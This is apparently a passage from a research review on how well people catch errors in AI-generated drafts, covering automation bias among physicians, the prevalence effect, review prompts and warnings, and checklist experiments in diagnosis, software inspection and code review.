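The averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, and all six cases were equally hard, the second group got the diagnosis right about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

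These results don't measure how often physicians detected errors. A physician could miss an error by never opening ChatGPT's recommendation and still reach the right diagnosis, or notice the error and still choose the wrong one.

Everyone in the trial had received AI training, so it can't support Ashoo's reading that training made no difference. Sánchez (2026) makes this point in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, and concludes that training did not prevent the effect in these physicians. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. Even so, twenty hours of training, which included practice in evaluating AI output, left plenty of errors for a checklist or another safeguard to catch.

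There was also no group working without AI, so the trial cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Other experiments have that comparison:

- Sánchez describes ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service who read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.
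- Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate than having no explanation, while correct ones gave no significant benefit.
- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline.

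Together, these findings are reasonable evidence of automation bias, though the effect may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### What changes when errors become rarer

GPT-4o is an old model by late-2026 standards, and the experimenters deliberately made errors common. The AI was wrong in four of Biro's 18 drafts, in half of the trial's cases for the group with flawed advice, and in half of Zhou's answers. Error rates in deployed tools vary widely with the task and with what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a census of three note-taking products in which 31% of notes had a verified failure. Evaluators in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found fabricated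 or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%) from a tool for primary care in Africa.

Rarer errors change what a reviewer's objection is worth. Suppose Zhou's trainees kept rejecting 26% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers among those accepted | Right answers among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 46% | 35% |
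| 20%, GPT-4o's approximate rate on the exam | 18% | 68% |
| 3.4%, as in the African tool | 2.9% | 94% |

At GPT-4o's own error rate, the trainees' review would have improved the accepted answers by only two percentage points, and two-thirds of their objections would have been mistaken. At an error rate of 3.4%, nearly all of their objections would be mistaken. Reviewers who repeatedly find that their objections were wrong will presumably stop raising them.

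People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, a related pattern that psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The experimenters told the students beforehand what proportion of cancerous cells to expect. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As the proportion rose, misses fell and false alarms increased.

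A majority vote of seven students slightly increased the misses at 10%, because when most people miss something, the vote misses it too. Two reviewers of a draft are more likely to stop an error if either can hold the draft back, since only one of them needs to notice it. Cell images differ greatly from written medical advice, so the 51.1% figure does not carry over, though the direction of the effect probably does.

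If so, Lijo's model overestimates reviewers of good AI. They would spend less time checking, as in the model, and would also find fewer errors per minute.

A more accurate model would give the trial's physicians better advice in most cases and less practice at rejecting advice. It would not make the planted errors easier to spot. The clinicians in the *npj Digital Medicine* study would have fewer hallucinations to find, and those might be subtler if newer models have stopped making the obvious mistakes.

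Patients could still be safer if physicians caught a smaller share of errors, provided the AI made fewer of them. In 1,000 messages at Biro's error rate, 222 drafts would be wrong, and physicians who missed two-thirds of them would send 148. At an error rate of 3.4%, 34 drafts would be wrong, and physicians who missed nine out of ten would send about 31. This may not hold once people start to use the AI for work where errors do more harm.

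Epping and colleagues also found a partial remedy. On a commercial platform where people label medical images, the researchers kept the true share of cancerous cells at 20%, but raised it to 50% among the images that came with feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest. An employer could try something similar by slipping known errors into the drafts its staff review and telling them afterwards what they missed.

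### Why reviewers miss errors

Most of these experiments recorded which errors reviewers missed but not why, so sorting the misses by cause takes some guesswork. Many seem to have happened because the reviewer did not check, checked without access to the source, or lacked the knowledge to judge.

When a physician sends a message unedited with a misspelled drug name, the most likely explanation is that the physician did not look, because the error was on the page and seeing it took no rare expertise. The breast-screening study gives more direct evidence, because the researchers tracked the readers' eyes and their gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. A checklist can address this cause most directly, especially with an item that the reviewer cannot answer from memory, such as "Drug name, copied from the medication list".

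Some evidence suggests that prompting helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Those who saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The rating may have helped simply by identifying the bad advice, which a printed checklist can't do.

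Reviewers can find other errors only by checking the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a patient's record stated that doctors had increased a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse, which is a common reason. A clinician discovered only by reading the full record that the dose had gone up because the patient was tolerating the drug, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Zhou's trainees faced a similar limit because they were not allowed to look anything up.

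A checklist helps here only if the reviewer can get to the source in reasonable time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so any checklist may fail when the source record is two systems away from the tool. A checklist item for the page number will at least be visibly blank if the reviewer could not find the page.

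Professionals find more errors when the source is easy to consult or they already know what it contains. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors are probably easier to catch than a plausible but false reason for a change of dose, because a misheard word often reads as nonsense and clinicians may well remember what they dictated.

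Lack of knowledge is hardest for a checklist to fix. Ashoo divides verification into checking that the sources exist and contain what the AI claims, checking that the AI interpreted them properly, and checking that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. A checklist can guide a novice through the sources but can't teach them to judge the conclusion, and an item such as "advice is clinically appropriate" requires a judgment they may be unable to make. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, recommends that teaching about hallucinations go beyond simple checklists for a similar reason. It also cites research in which even expert evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of a hallucination and how dangerous it was.

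But whoever writes the checklist can give the reviewer some specific knowledge. With an item for the date of the current vaccination guidance, even a physician who did not know that the guidance had changed would probably have noticed the outdated advice in Biro's experiment. A checklist can also require the reviewer to pass certain kinds of content to someone better qualified.

Expertise does not guarantee that reviewers will catch AI errors either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

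The missed ketoacidosis in the child looks like the same kind of error. Primary care physicians know the signs, and the patient's message described them, but 15 of the 20 did not correct the draft, which attributed them to a stomach virus. None of the three causes quite explains this, unless failing to look includes reading the message with the AI's answer already in mind. A checkbox for "patient's message reviewed" would hardly have helped, since many of the 15 could have ticked it truthfully. An item asking for the most dangerous condition that fits the symptoms might have helped more, particularly if the physician had to answer it before seeing the draft.

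## Experiments that change what the reviewer of AI output must do

The most useful experiment would give the same flawed AI drafts to two groups of professionals, only one of which had a verification checklist, and count the errors each group found. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web in late 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed another part of the reviewer's task, for instance by requiring a correction, asking a question or marking a doubtful recommendation in red.

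### Checklists without a trial

*Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem*, an article on chatbots in dietetics, proposes a checklist of five questions about AI nutrition advice. The first is whether a value comes from a product label or database, or whether the model inferred it. The article does not claim to show that the questions reduce misinformation. *Terminologia Anatomica Compliance in Generative Artificial Intelligence Outputs*, which covers anatomy teaching material, sets a minimum standard for completing each of four steps. In the terminology step, for example, the reviewer must confirm or explain every term that stays in.

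*AIRA* (2026) is an inspection list for AI-written code. Reviewers mark each check as a pass, a fail or unknown, and for the most critical checks they treat "unknown" as a fail until someone has tested the running program. Its largest comparison with human-written code applied the checks to 1,910 files from 135 AI-attributed and 279 human-written projects. The comparison can show how often each kind of code fails the checks, but not whether reviewers find more faults with the list than without it.

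There is a controlled comparison of working with and without a list for a related task, testing a language model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method in which testers work through a list of abilities the model should have and write tests for each. In a user study, people with no experience of the task had two hours to look for faults in a leading model of the time. Those with the list covered more abilities, wrote many more tests and found many more severe problems than those without it, although they also had to learn a new tool.

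That is encouraging for coverage, since the unaided testers evidently did not think of many places to look. But a list of places to look helps less with reviewing a draft, because the reviewer has to decide whether a given sentence is right, while a tester can keep inventing cases until the model fails on one.

### When flagging an error means more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), by far the largest of the related experiments, made one small change to the form that reviewers filled in. It asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers, customers and so on.) The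 workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the "AI" suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

Beck and colleagues tested two versions of the task. A worker who chose "incorrect" could move on in one version but had to type the correct value in the other. The researchers predicted that workers would flag fewer errors if they had to type corrections, because survey research had found that respondents who notice that one answer brings extra questions tend to favour the other answer.

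According to the abstract, requiring corrections "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". This is right about the flags, but workers who had to type corrections gave the right verdict on 68% of the suggestions, compared with 66% for workers who did not, although the abstract gives the impression that they did worse overall. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.028). It disappears in a regression that controls for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task.

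The abstract sounds worse than the results because it leaves out false alarms, where workers mark correct figures as wrong. Workers who had to supply a correction missed more wrong figures, but they also raised fewer false alarms, which at least made up for the extra misses. The accuracy score covers seven suggestions per person, four of them wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement made workers miss 3 more of every 100 wrong figures. Accuracy could then rise by two points only if they also raised about 9 fewer false alarms per 100 correct figures.

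Whether that is a good trade depends on how much time each kind of mistake takes. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong, and the same hypothetical changes apply. They would let through 1.5 more errors and avoid about 80 false alarms, so their accuracy would rise by about eight points. With Lijo's times of 600 minutes for an escaped error and 3 for a lookup, the extra errors would take 900 minutes and the avoided false alarms would save about 250, so the firm would lose about 650 minutes overall even though its reviewers were more accurate.

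The requirement may also have had two effects, which the experiment can't separate. Some workers probably chose "correct" to avoid typing. Others may have looked up the right value in the table, found that it matched the AI's, and changed their minds. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the flagged ones. This would remove the reason to avoid flagging, but also the second look at the table.

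### What the emissions workers caught

How many errors the workers found depended heavily on the kind of error.

| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A slip in the number itself, such as confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A number that breaks the reporting rules | 31% |

If wrong years and wrong scopes are counted separately, the average across the four types is about 67%, twice the highest rate at which doctors caught AI errors unaided. The workers were not experts, but their task was much easier because the form showed them a single claim, with its source on the same screen and a direct question about it. A good checklist item is meant to create the same conditions for reviewing a claim within a long draft.

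The third row shows a limit. Every screen also listed conditions that a correct value has to meet, such as covering the whole company and being in tonnes. This list was close to a checklist, but workers didn't have to answer it. Because every group saw it, the experiment can't show whether it helped. Workers still missed 69% of the errors that violated these conditions. In BlackBerry's table, the suggested value was right, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

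Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. These workers flagged slightly more suggestions but were no more accurate. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been doing their best. The bonus was also unlikely to teach them the reporting rules.

Beck and colleagues found that people judged the remaining seven suggestions about the same whether the first three were all correct or all wrong. The researchers had expected a bad start to make people suspicious and a good one to make them complacent.

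Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they raised more false alarms. However, the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, and only 1,230 of the workers had taken the attitude survey. Sceptics also had an advantage because more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong. In a draft with one wrong figure in twenty, the same scepticism might produce mostly false alarms.

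The 2026 version of *Bias in the Loop*, in *Harvard Data Science Review*, has a more sober abstract. It drops the phrase about reduced engagement and a reference to "dangerous overreliance" among people who like automation, and it now explains the task and the typing requirement. It still reports that workers accepted more wrong suggestions, and still omits that they raised fewer false alarms and were no less accurate. The sample and the main findings are the same.

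The experiment has two further weaknesses as evidence about professional review. Ten tables may be too few for the burden of typing corrections to build up, and Beck and colleagues think the effect could grow in a longer task. Also, no group extracted the figures without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't measure how much the suggestions themselves misled people.

### Questions about the AI's plan

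The workers in Beck's study did the extra work after giving a verdict. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) placed the extra work before the final verdict, as a cognitive forcing function, and applied it to the AI's plan, the list of proposed steps that many AI tools now show users. Checking six steps should be quicker than checking a 500-word draft, and one bad step may explain several faults in the text.

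The 214 participants, also recruited online, reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had produced the plans and drafts beforehand. Three of the five plans had a planted error, which carried into the draft. One of these plans had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant extra steps.

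Participants rated how ready the output was, answered a prompt, rated it again and wrote feedback to the AI. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the error, or rightly found none. The prompt depended on the group:

- The control group only clicked "Proceed".
- The assumptions group picked a step in the plan and worked out what the AI must have assumed, choosing from a few options or writing their own answer.
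- The what-if group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The last group answered both prompts.

According to the abstract, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". People in that group accepted flawed output least often, and people in the what-if group accepted it most often. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group in this comparison. The result is evidence that the assumptions prompt was better than the what-if prompt, but it doesn't establish whether either was better than a "Proceed" button.

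A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results in two ways. As printed, it shows the assumptions group with less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), which would mean that the prompt did harm. In the raw results, that group was the most accurate of the four. The second analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show them doing worse.

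The analysis may have accidentally treated inaccurate feedback as the outcome, which would explain both contradictions. If so, the assumptions prompt would have more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt, and the experiment would be good evidence for the prompt. Without a correction or reanalysis, it is hard to count the study as evidence for or against forcing functions.

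Uneven dropout may also have skewed the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started out almost equal in size, but 60 people finished in the control group and 45 in the assumptions group. If the 15 or so extra dropouts were the less patient participants, the assumptions group would have looked better whatever the prompt did. The main significance test also appears to treat each person's verdicts on the three flawed outputs as coming from three different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

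Interviews with 12 other people help explain how the prompts worked. Participants often went back to the source material while answering, including some who had barely looked at it before. One had skimmed a draft plan without knowing where to start checking. While answering the prompt about assumptions, this person noticed that the plan relied on information that was not in the source material.

People's ratings of how helpful the prompts were were a poor guide to how much the prompts helped. In the main experiment, people rated the two prompts together as most helpful, but that group did not do significantly better than any other. The assumptions prompt had the best raw results, and people also found it the least demanding. In the earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

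### Giving fact-checkers a list of questions

An AI could write a new checklist for each draft instead of relying on general items. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Confirmation bias*. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, using a trial task to select conscientious ones, and gave each 48 two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

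For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4. They knew it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave the probability that each answer was right. Half of them also received about six research questions that GPT-4 had written and ranked by priority. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the top two were about the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the answers.

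The lists of research questions did not help. Freelancers who had them got 73% of the answers right, and those without got 74%. Scores within each group varied so little that the experiment practically rules out a gain of more than about one percentage point. When GPT-4 was wrong, the two groups were about equally accurate. When it was right, the group with the lists became less confident in its answer than the other group.

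The study ran in two waves. In the first, with 67 people, the group with the lists did significantly worse than the other group (72% against 74%). In the second, with 39 people, it did about as well (75% against 74%). By then, Recchia and colleagues had introduced a $15 bonus for each correct answer and told people more clearly that they could research for longer than 20 minutes. Either change might have removed the disadvantage, or it might have disappeared by chance, since the second wave was small.

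The lists probably failed partly because many of the research questions were weak. Subject experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert somewhere useful. Yet whenever GPT-4 was wrong, the experts judged at least one question on the list likely to help expose the mistake. The freelancers may have spent their time on the other questions or lacked the knowledge to use what they found.

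Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion. A wrong answer in law or surgery can contain many true statements, and each one that checks out makes the whole answer look sounder. The same could happen with a checklist if a reviewer confirms five easy items and is already convinced before checking the decisive one.

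Ten other freelancers answered the questions without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Scores among those who saw GPT-4's answers clustered around 74%, very close to GPT-4's own accuracy. The group of ten was small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign it at random, but the contrast suggests that seeing an answer first moves both strong and weak researchers' scores towards the AI's.

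An earlier experiment in the same paper tried to counter this pull by presenting the case for both sides. Each of the 192 participants discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model, and half first read its arguments for each of the two answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but people who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong. That comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

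Giving reviewers evidence may work better than giving them questions, because they can't skip the step of finding a source. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that people detected more hallucinations when they saw web search results with the AI's answers. They also thought less of the AI, which the paper describes as a dilemma for developers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that came with source citations. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

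### Pointing at the suspect passage

Recchia's freelancers got a list for every answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Another approach is to warn the reviewer only where something looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of this approach with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians who got warnings first saw a general accuracy figure for ChatGPT, then a score and a traffic light with each recommendation.

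Their 7.6-point gain in diagnostic reasoning scores had a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. If the whole gain came from the half of the cases with planted errors, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points each. In the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, the same share of bad advice lowered scores by 14 points overall, so the warnings may have undone about half of the harm. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants.

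The score measures reasoning about a diagnosis, including the evidence for and against it. It doesn't show how many of the planted errors the physicians noticed, or how often a warning led them to reject good advice. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light together, so it can't separate their effects. The light seems more likely to have helped, since a good overall record is at least as much a reason to trust a bad recommendation as to question it. The trial's registration planned for 50 participants, but 72 took part. The larger sample is an advantage, provided that nobody decided on it after looking at early results.

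Each light was based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families, so the physicians had, in effect, three earlier reviewers. The errors may have been easier for these models to detect than errors in practice, because the researchers planted them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may well make the same one, and the light could then be green.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a randomised experiment with 400 people on logical reasoning questions and on estimating numbers from images. The researchers tested highlighting the words the model was least certain of, keeping a disclaimer on the screen, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. But in general, none made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice,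 and in some versions people became more confident after a poor decision.

A model's uncertainty about a word is a weak clue to whether a statement is false, because the model may assign similar probabilities to two equally good words and a high probability to an invented fact. The physicians' lights were based on a judgment of the whole recommendation, which may be why they did better, though the tasks and participants were also very different.

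*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024), by Gosline, Zhang and colleagues from MIT and Accenture, describes a field experiment in which Accenture staff wrote summaries with the help of AI text. Coloured highlighting marked possible errors and omissions. The team reported that highlighting helped staff correct more errors, but that the heaviest version slowed them down. Accenture advises companies on adopting AI, so it had a commercial interest in finding a cheap remedy. The AI models of that time are now long out of date.

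### Suspicion, information and cost

A change to the review task can make people more suspicious of AI outputs without making them better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and an accuracy score alone doesn't show whether this has happened. The table therefore compares reviewers' scores under four of the changes with the score a reviewer would get by accepting every output. The third row comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which some people saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations.

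| Change to the task | Accepting everything | Review without the change | Review with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading arguments for both answers | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Receiving questions to research | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| Seeing fuller advice with explanations | 75% | 62% | 67% |
| Typing the correct value after "incorrect" | 43% | 66% | 68% |

Only the emissions workers did better than they would have by accepting every AI suggestion, and most of the AI suggestions they reviewed were wrong. In the other three experiments, people overruled the AI too often when it was right and too rarely when it was wrong. Their reviews may still have been useful if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

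In the third row's experiment, fuller advice raised people's scores without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all versions of the experiment, people rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Fuller advice made them accept more of both, which raised the score because three-quarters of the advice was right. Beck's typing requirement had much the same effect because it made "incorrect" the more tiresome answer.

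Prompts that apply to every output are prone to this problem. A standing disclaimer does not show which sentence is wrong, so a reviewer who takes it seriously can only become warier of everything. To do better, a prompt has to lead the reviewer to evidence. The assumptions prompt apparently did so for some of the people in Ghosh's interviews, while most of the questions on Recchia's lists did not lead to useful evidence. A generic checklist also applies to every output, and its results likely depend on whether people open the source to answer it.

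A warning attached to a specific passage shows the reviewer where the error is, and the physicians' trial is the best sign so far that this helps. But reviewers may check less carefully where there is no warning, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done when the AI failed to flag a cancer. Highlighting also can't show omissions unless the software compares the draft with its source and marks the gaps separately.

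Designers can accidentally make flagging an error more work than accepting the draft. A form that asks for a reason, a reference or a correction only when the reviewer objects looks rigorous, but accepting the draft remains the quickest way to finish. The code inspection list in *AIRA*, for example, requires a file path, a line number and a description for a fail, but nothing more for a pass. Beck's results suggest that reviewers using such a form would raise fewer false alarms and miss more real faults, unless a pass took as much work as a fail.

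## Experiments with checklists in diagnosis, software inspection and auditing

Researchers in medicine, software engineering and auditing have tested checklists by giving them to some people and not others, then comparing how well the two groups judged the same cases. This kind of experiment has not been done for AI drafts. Checklists helped in some experiments, made no difference in others, and apparently did harm in a few. Much of the variation seems to come from what people had to do for each item.

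### Reminders and lists of diagnoses

General checklists for diagnosis prompt the doctor to pause, reflect or consider alternatives, whatever the symptoms. Specific ones list things to consider for a particular complaint, such as the possible causes of breathlessness. General checklists are attractive because one list fits every patient and a doctor can memorize it. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* describes building a general checklist from published classifications of cognitive errors, with letters or keywords standing for the items.

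In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues tested both ideas on 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, all played by the same actor. Students could order any of 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of the heart, then gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence.

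A control group did only that. A second group also had to list and rank every diagnosis they considered, which amounts to a general reminder to consider alternatives. The remaining students got the same instruction plus a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for three of the six patients. The researchers used two versions of the list, so that each patient's diagnosis was on the list for some students but not for others. They warned the students that the right diagnosis might be missing.

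| What the students had | Right diagnosis in their own notes | Right final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Instruction and a list without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| Instruction and a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

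A list that contained the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 points. The general instruction raised it by only 4, which could easily be chance. A list without the right diagnosis lowered accuracy by 6 points, but that could be chance too. Adjusting for case difficulty reduced the drop to 3 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point drop to a 9-point gain.

The students' notes help explain the gain. Recognising a diagnosis is easier than recalling it, and students whose checklist included the right diagnosis were much more likely to write it down. Students given the general instruction had to think of alternatives themselves. They wrote down about four, roughly as many as people in earlier studies had considered without any instruction.

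The possible harm is more surprising. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis wrote it in their notes about as often as students with no list (66% against 69%), so the list hardly stopped them from thinking of it, but they were less likely to settle on it. Dividing final accuracy by the share of notes that contained the answer gives about 65% for these students, compared with 77% for those given only the instruction. If the difference is real, students may have found the right diagnosis less plausible because it was not among the 17 on the list.

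Students' confidence rose by about 10 points after adjustment, whether or not the list contained the right diagnosis. So the students with the incomplete list were more confident than the control group but no more accurate. Neither list changed how many tests students ordered or how relevant the tests were.

Even so, a list can be useful when it often omits the right diagnosis. Using the raw figures from the table, a list that contained the right diagnosis in a share *p* of cases would give an accuracy of 0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*), which is higher than the control group's 49% if *p* is above about 19%. A real list would probably need to include the right diagnosis more often than that, because these students knew that theirs was unreliable. Doctors who used a list that was nearly always complete would presumably trust it more, and might do worse when a patient's disease was missing from it.

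Other experiments mostly found similar results for general reminders, but not always for specific lists. In a 2013 experiment by Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda, cited by Kämmer and colleagues, lists of diagnoses improved accuracy in difficult cases, while general reminders did not substantially reduce errors. But *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, found no significant benefit from lists of diagnoses (p = 0.56). Those trainees spent only about a minute on each written case, which may have left little time to use a list.

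### Checking an interpretation that already exists

The Berlin students had to come up with a diagnosis, whereas someone reviewing an AI draft has to decide whether to keep an existing answer. Experiments on electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, come closer to this. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015), 16 participants interpreted 12 ECGs and then verified their own interpretations. They used a checklist of a tracing's key features for half of the ECGs and had only a prompt to think analytically for the other half.

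Participants corrected more of their errors with the checklist, and eye tracking showed that they also examined the key features more closely. This is direct evidence that a checklist can send a reviewer back to the source, although 16 people is a small sample. The prompt to be analytical called for the same kind of care but didn't direct participants to particular features. Sibbald and others later compared a checklist about bias with one of ECG knowledge, and Kämmer and colleagues cite that 2019 experiment among the evidence for giving doctors specific content.

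*Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes two Canadian cardiology studies in which checklists improved accuracy. In one, experts used a checklist to verify their diagnoses, and in the other, doctors reviewed a physical examination of the heart. In a third study, which used a checklist of symptoms, accuracy was no different than with usual care.

Knowledge may explain part of the difference. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, paediatricians looked for ECG abnormalities linked to a risk of sudden death in children. A short checklist did not significantly improve how many they detected or how appropriately they referred patients to specialists. The paper suggests that a checklist can't make up for a lack of expertise, and that people who focus on the listed features may miss others.

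Students in the Berlin experiment had far less experience but still gained a great deal, because their list required different knowledge. An item that names a feature of an ECG helps only someone who can tell whether the feature is abnormal. A list of diagnoses, like the one used in Berlin, supplies possible answers, and a student who has forgotten about a disease may still know its signs on seeing its name.

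### Turning items into procedures

In software engineering, reviewers often inspect a requirements specification, which sets out what a program must do, before anyone writes the program. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three ways of reading one. One group of reviewers used no particular method. Another had a checklist of questions about common faults but had to work out for themselves how to answer them.

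The rest used scenario-based reading, in which each team member follows a different procedure for finding one class of fault. The researchers made the scenarios by replacing checklist items with steps for carrying them out. For example, a reviewer looking for inconsistent data listed the data objects in the document, noted each one's type and permitted values, and checked that the rest of the document used them accordingly.

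The 48 participants, graduate students in computer science, worked in 16 teams of three, and each team inspected two specifications. Reviewers with scenarios found a higher share of the faults than reviewers with checklists or with no method. Reviewers with checklists did no better than those with no method.

Reviewers who used scenarios were better at finding the faults that their own procedure targeted and no worse at finding the others, even though a reviewer tracing data types, for example, could easily have overlooked a missing function.

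In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, and found the same pattern. But Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio replicated the experiment independently in 1997 and found no evidence that scenarios worked better. Scenarios may help only if they suit the document and reviewers have enough time to learn them.

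In the three-part model of checking, a checklist mainly raises coverage. That does not help much if reviewers already know the common faults, or if they read each item but only glance over the document. *Beyond Accuracy*, in which a list of abilities helped people find faults in a language model, may have had a better result because its testers had no experience of the task. A scenario is meant to raise execution and detection as well, by requiring reviewers to produce something as they check. For example, to fill in a table of data types, a reviewer has to at least look at them.

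Dividing the work also deals with reviewers' shared blind spots. With the invented numbers used earlier, two reviewers with the same checklist catch 53% of errors if they are otherwise independent, and 45% if their misses are strongly linked. If each instead takes half of the kinds of error on the list and, with a procedure to follow, executes 90% of the checks and detects 80% of the errors checked, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 58%, even if neither notices anything in the other's half. The gain disappears if reviewers following the procedures are less thorough than that, so dividing the work is worthwhile only if it improves the checks.

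Porter's experiments also measured the effect of meetings where reviewers pooled their findings. The meetings turned up some new faults, but reviewers failed to report about as many that they had found alone. An organisation using several reviewers might therefore do better to collect their written findings than to rely on a discussion.

People tend not to make some of the checks that code from an AI assistant needs. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of scientific programming, found that 53% of researchers' accounts of checking AI-written code mentioned running it, but only 19% mentioned reading it. Checks against an independent standard were rarer. About 9% of accounts mentioned consulting documentation, published work or a reference implementation, 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with a known result, and 3% mentioned using a test suite.

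Code that contains a wrong formula can still run without errors and draw a plausible graph. The checklist item "code runs without errors" would therefore mostly record what researchers already do. An item modelled on a scenario might ask them to run the code on a case with a known answer, then enter both the code's result and that answer. This would probably add more, although that is an extrapolation from inspections of written requirements by people who had no AI.

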